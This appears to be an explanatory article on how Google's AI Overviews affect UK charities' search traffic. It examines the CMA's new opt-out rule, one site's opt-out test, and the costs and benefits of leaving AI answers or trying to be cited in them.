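When Zoe Amar, co-author of the Charity Digital Skills Report, invited British charities to take part in the annual survey, she listed the questions it set out to ask, including whether communities can find information and services "in a world of AI-powered search" (Amar (2026), in *How is your charity really finding digital and AI right now?*). The survey received a record 807 responses, 71% of them from small charities, according to UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026).

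According to the published summary, quoted in The Wheel's *New Publication* (2026), AI is changing how people search for and reach information and services. This doesn't show how many people now fail to find a service, and neither UK Fundraising nor Ballam, who interviewed Amar about the results, gives a figure.

Only 6% of the 807 charities, or about 48, have researched how the people they serve use AI, though 79% use AI in their own work. A charity may know how many visits its website has lost without knowing whether the missing visitors found help elsewhere.

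In the same survey, 22% of charities said their digital services weren't reaching diverse and marginalised communities. AI Overviews may have little to do with that, since people without a good internet connection or confidence online had trouble reaching these services long before 2024. These people may still be the most at risk from a poor summary, if they find it harder to check it against other sources. About half of charities help the people they serve get online, but Amar told Ballam that this help very rarely covers AI.

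A lack of money limits what charities can do to find out more. In 2026, 17% received funding from grant-makers for digital costs, down from 30% a year earlier, and 63% named finances as the biggest barrier to digital progress. But some of the missing evidence would cost little to collect. A helpline could ask each caller where they found the number and compare the answers from year to year.

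## Leaving AI Overviews or trying to be cited in them

A charity that loses visits to AI Overviews can remove its pages from them or try to appear in them more often. Since 3 December 2026, a UK rule has required Google to let websites leave AI answers while staying in the ordinary results. So far there is no good evidence that leaving brings visitors back. Appearing more often is not certain to help either, since Save the Children did so while its clicks fell.

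### What the UK rule requires

The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search on 10 October 2025, consulted on a rule for website owners in January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as "any party that makes content available on the web", which includes charities of any size. The rule covers AI answers shown to people in the UK and lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

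| Subject | What Google must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out | Let publishers keep their content, including a single folder of pages, out of AI answers | 3 December 2026 |
| Opting out page by page | Let publishers do the same for single pages | 3 March 2027 |
| Ranking | Not push a site down the ordinary results, or otherwise penalise it, for opting out | 3 December 2026 |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give readers a clear way to open them | 3 December 2026 |
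| Data | Give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers | 3 December 2026 |

The rule covers both the pages Google fetches to answer a search and the pages it trains its model on. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the rule, says Google does not have to remove text a model has already learned from. So Gemini could keep repeating what it learned from a charity's myeloma page, without linking to the page, even after the charity had opted out. To limit future training, the charity also has to use a separate control called Google-Extended.

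According to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*, Google has said, in line with the rule, that opting out will not affect a site's position in the ordinary results. A second rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. A single charity would struggle to prove a breach, because its rankings also move with every core update.

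The attribution duty is weaker. Google may balance it against design and user experience, and the CMA dropped a proposal to make Google publish measures of how accurate its answers are. Google need only explain the steps it takes to check accuracy.

Several organisations asked for a complaints process that would let publishers get errors corrected. The CMA refused, partly because Google's index covers several billion websites. It pointed out that publishers can withdraw the affected pages, and that Google already collects feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI Overviews. So a cancer charity that finds dangerous dietary advice in an AI Overview has no right under this rule to a correction. Withdrawing the charity's own page wouldn't help if the advice came from another website.

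### What works now, and who has used it

Google began offering the opt-out to some UK websites in June 2026, as PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reported, and extended it worldwide on 31 August. The opt-out is a single Search Console switch that covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's other AI search features, so a charity can't leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode. Many publishers had asked for separate switches, but the CMA decided that these might make the choice too complicated, and Google argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one product.

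Google added the required click data to Search Console on 1 December. It has also begun to tag the links that people in the UK follow from AI answers, according to *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (Southern, 2026).

The tag may be more useful to a health charity than the click data. Search Console doesn't show what visitors do after they click, but the tag lets the charity's own software track this, such as whether they open the helpline page or sign up for a newsletter. The CMA preferred the tag to having Google rate the quality of its own clicks, because publishers can then judge visits by their own standards. However, if someone opens a page from an AI Overview and shares the link, visits through that link also carry the tag, so the charity also needs to check which site each visitor came from.

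No charity seems to have announced that it has opted out. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of reporting by Digiday, says news publishers were also hesitant. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" because nobody knew how many clicks they would lose. That obstacle has mostly disappeared, but only in the past few days.

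Better information on use of the opt-out should become available. In the first year, Google must send the CMA a report every six months that includes how many publishers use each control, and the CMA expects to have Google publish a summary. The CMA also plans to look at use by different types of publisher, but has not said whether charities will be counted as a separate type.

### Why leaving may not bring visitors back

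When a charity opts out of AI Overviews, Google can still write one from other websites. The overview still appears above the ordinary links, but it no longer links to the charity.

Suppose a charity's myeloma page is the first ordinary result for 1,000 searches with an AI Overview at the top. At the average rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the page would get about 120 clicks, compared with 230 without the AI Overview. Opting out doesn't remove the AI Overview, so the charity wouldn't regain the 110 lost clicks. It would also lose any clicks on its link in the summary, though Pew's data suggest there would be very few.

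The result would be different if Google stopped showing a summary because the charity had left. Google says it shows one only when it is confident of the quality, so this could happen for a very rare disease that only one charity explains well. It is much less likely for leukaemia, which the NHS, other charities, hospitals and commercial sites all cover.

If all the British blood cancer charities left AI Overviews together, they would have a better chance of changing what Google shows, but Google could still draw on the NHS and foreign websites. Each charity would also be tempted to stay in and gain the links the others had given up. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation said AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave.

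News publishers want Google to pay for their articles, and the threat of leaving AI Overviews strengthens their position. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports this argument from a Press Gazette event in July. The CMA has told Parliament that it may work on payment for content if the rule doesn't secure a fair exchange. Most charities lack this reason to leave. A charity might welcome the money, but it publishes its health information so that people can have it for free.

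### One website that tried it

In the most detailed public test, a search specialist opted a single website out of Google's AI answers for 28 days. Shepard (2026) reported in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that links to the site disappeared from AI answers within an hour. In the example search, the site still ranked first in the ordinary results, and the AI answer still appeared, with links to other websites.

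| Measure | Shepard's figure |
|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features before opting out | 500 to 1,000 a day |
| Share of the site's search impressions | About 10% |
| Estimated click-through rate in AI features | 0.9% (range 0.7% to 1.1%) |
| Overall click-through rate in Google Search | About 0.4% |
| Estimated share of the site's search clicks | About 21% |

The site lost roughly a fifth of its clicks from Google, and its ordinary search results gained no clicks to make up for the loss. Shepard estimates that those results got about 2.3% more clicks while the site also appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a website more when they see it twice.

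This second effect is very uncertain. At 750 AI impressions a day, the figures in the table imply about 30 clicks a day from Google, about seven of them from AI features. That leaves about 650 ordinary clicks over 28 days. The effect is 2.3% of those, or 15 clicks, but a total of 650 can easily vary by 25 through chance alone. The loss of nearly 190 AI clicks over the same period is too large to attribute to chance. But Google did not yet report those clicks separately, so Shepard estimated them by comparing periods with and without the opt-out, and a quiet month could have affected the result.

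A health charity would probably lose a smaller share. Shepard had worked to get the site cited in AI answers, and the 21% estimate is well above the roughly 8% of clicks that came from links in AI Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. People researching a professional subject may also open sources more often than people who only want to know what MGUS means.

Charities can now look up their own clicks from Google's AI answers instead of relying on another site's estimate. Wilson-Beales suggests adding up these clicks before deciding whether to leave AI Overviews, but points out that the total doesn't predict how many visits a charity would lose. Some of those people would reach the site through an ordinary link instead. The total also leaves out anyone the charity might win back by leaving.

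### What readers would get instead

For a charity, the effect on people who never click may matter more than the effect on visits. In the experiment, 72% of searches with an AI Overview ended without an organic click. At that rate, about 720 of every 1,000 people who search for the symptoms of myeloma would rely on what they read on Google's page or look for help elsewhere. If the charity's text makes the summary more accurate, leaving could give many of them a worse answer and would save a few visits at most.

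If a charity withdraws its pages from AI Overviews, Google could replace them with another good source, such as the NHS. It could also use an American hospital's page, which may describe treatments that the NHS doesn't offer and won't list a British helpline. Nobody has measured how withdrawing a good source affects the quality of answers. The effect might be small, because Gemini may rely more on what it learned in training than on the pages it cites.

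A charity still has a case for withdrawing a page from AI Overviews if Google repeatedly misuses it. The charity may not want its name beside advice that its nurses consider dangerous, since readers could reasonably think it had approved that advice. Withdrawing the page would protect the charity's reputation, but Google could still give a wrong answer based on another source. For example, the normal ranges for liver blood tests that worried the British Liver Trust are also on other websites.

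### The whole site or single pages

If a charity opted out its whole website, Google's AI answers could no longer use or link to any of its pages, not just those about disease. People also ask Google which charities help families with leukaemia, or where to donate after a disaster, and the AI answers to those searches might then recommend another charity.

Control over single pages would let a charity withdraw the one page that Google keeps misusing and leave the rest. The CMA expects this to make the opt-out usable for websites that can't realistically withdraw everything. Google objected that it would have to revisit pages constantly, at a cost to itself and to publishers, and that users would get inconsistent answers. The CMA saw no evidence that Google would need to revisit pages more often, but gave it three extra months to build the control.

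Until March, the rule requires control over folders, such as every page whose address begins with "/leukaemia/". That works well only if the charity has organised its website by subject. If all its health pages are in one folder, it can't treat leukaemia pages differently from myeloma pages without changing their addresses.

A charity can already keep a single page out of AI Overviews by a cruder method, forbidding Google to show any extract from it. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* notes that the company's older controls over featured snippets also apply to AI Overviews. But without an extract, the page's ordinary link loses its description, and people may be less likely to click on a bare title.

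Page-level control would also allow a better test than Shepard's. A charity with 40 pages on different conditions could pick 20 at random, opt them out for three months and compare the change in visits between the two groups. A core update or a seasonal dip would then probably affect both. Google might cite one of the remaining pages in place of a withdrawn one, so the charity should also count visits to the whole site. It might reasonably exclude pages on emergencies from the test.

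How practical a page-level control is depends on what Google builds. Google told the CMA that it would be disproportionate to require one that works quickly or that publishers can automate. In response, the CMA required the control to be effective and efficient but did not prescribe a design. A charity with thousands of pages would need more than a form that someone has to fill in for each page.

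### Trying to appear more often

Save the Children has instead tried to be cited in AI Overviews. It told McPhee that its appearances in them had risen by 303%. It still had fewer clicks in July 2026 than a year earlier. One Further found a similar pattern among cultural organisations, whose visibility in AI Overviews rose while their search traffic fell.

Much of the 303% increase could have happened without any work by the charity, because Google was showing AI Overviews on more searches. In Similarweb's American figures, the share of searches with an AI Overview nearly tripled in a year. If searches relevant to Save the Children followed the same pattern, its appearances would have almost tripled even if it had changed nothing. Its own efforts might then account for a further rise of about 40%, which would still be a good result. To find out, the charity would have to compare its results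 with those of similar charities over the same period.

Appearing more often in AI answers may also bring few visits. Suppose a charity's links go from 10,000 to 40,300 AI impressions a month. At Shepard's click rate of 0.9%, clicks from AI answers would rise from 90 to about 360. If the charity also lost 5% of its 10,000 ordinary monthly clicks, it would lose 500 clicks and gain only about 270. These figures are invented, apart from the click rate and the size of the rise, but a charity can now replace them with its own.

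A mention in an AI answer might help a charity in other ways, for instance if someone remembers its name and looks it up later. Counting clicks from AI answers misses those later visits. The charity could check whether searches for its name rise after it appears in more AI answers, though an advertising campaign would also increase those searches.

The agency Platypus Digital scored 15 large charities on their visibility in AI search in July 2026 and found that a big brand doesn't guarantee visibility, which is mildly encouraging for smaller charities. But 15 charities are too few to show which features of a website lead to a high score. Google's answers can also change when someone repeats a search, so a low score on one day could be partly bad luck.

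### Whether the techniques work

Agencies now offer many techniques for getting cited, such as putting a short answer at the top of a page, adding statistics or writing headings as questions. Martinez's survey of 45 studies, published in July 2026, found no technique that had a consistent effect across platforms, so a change that helps a page in ChatGPT may do nothing in Google.

One of these techniques could still work consistently in Google alone. But a charity that pays for help getting cited in AI Overviews should ask for recent results from Google, because Google changes its models and layouts several times a year.

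A technique that works for one charity may also stop working when others copy it, because an AI Overview cites a limited number of sources. If every charity that writes about myeloma puts a short answer at the top of its page, none gains an advantage over the others, though readers may find the pages easier to use.

In *AI features and your website*, Google tells website owners that they need no special files or code to appear in AI answers and that its usual search advice still applies. Google has an interest in discouraging tricks, but Martinez's survey gives charities little reason to ignore this advice. It is worth checking that Google has indexed the important pages and that no old setting stops it from showing extracts.

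Because AI Overviews more often leave things out than get them wrong, a charity could also write its pages so that a partial summary does less harm. If a page gives the normal range for a liver test in one paragraph and explains three paragraphs later that a normal result doesn't rule out disease, the summary may include only the range. Putting both in the same sentence might make the warning harder to leave out. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it takes little work and also helps people who read the page itself.

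Charities that pay for tools to track their AI visibility can now check the results against Google's figures. Such a tool typically sends a fixed set of questions to AI systems and counts how often the charity appears, while Search Console records how often real people saw the charity's links. Wilson-Beales notes that a difference between the two is a reason to look at which questions the tool uses, not proof that the tool is wrong. The tools can still track things that Google's figures leave out, including competitors, mentions without a link and, most important for a health charity, whether the answer is correct.

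### Relying less on factual searches

The remaining options are to offer things that a summary can't easily replace, or to reach people without an ordinary search result.

The growth of Blood Cancer UK's forum and of Reddit's communities about personal experience is some evidence in favour of forums and personal stories, but it doesn't show that a charity would gain by starting a forum now. The effect on Reddit largely disappeared after AI Mode arrived, and a new forum has no conversations to attract visitors. It also needs moderators who know what to do when a member writes about suicide or stops taking a medicine. Publishing patients' accounts alongside its medical pages would be cheaper for a small charity.

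Interactive tools have looked safer because Mackereth and Foong found that searches for them rarely brought up an AI Overview. A charity could offer a symptom diary or a list of questions to take to a consultant. This advantage may not last, since Google now puts interactive tools in some AI Overviews. Google could probably reproduce a simple calculator more easily than a service in which a nurse reads what users enter.

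Charities can email people without going through Google. The Brain Tumour Charity's donations, which it attributes to campaigns, held steady while its web traffic fell. But email reaches only people who have already joined the list, not someone who has just been diagnosed, and many subscribers may have joined while reading a page they found through search. To replace lost sign-ups, a charity could ask hospital clinics to hand out a leaflet with a web address or a code to scan, which would also give people the helpline number before they search.

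A charity needs only staff time to use Google Ad Grants, but there is little evidence that the grant protects visits, and Torchbox's health clients saw click-through rates fall on their grant-funded advertisements too. The grant may help more with searches for a helpline or a support group than with searches for a definition, because a summary can't give people someone to talk to. A charity can test this within its existing grant by advertising on both kinds of search and counting the calls that follow.
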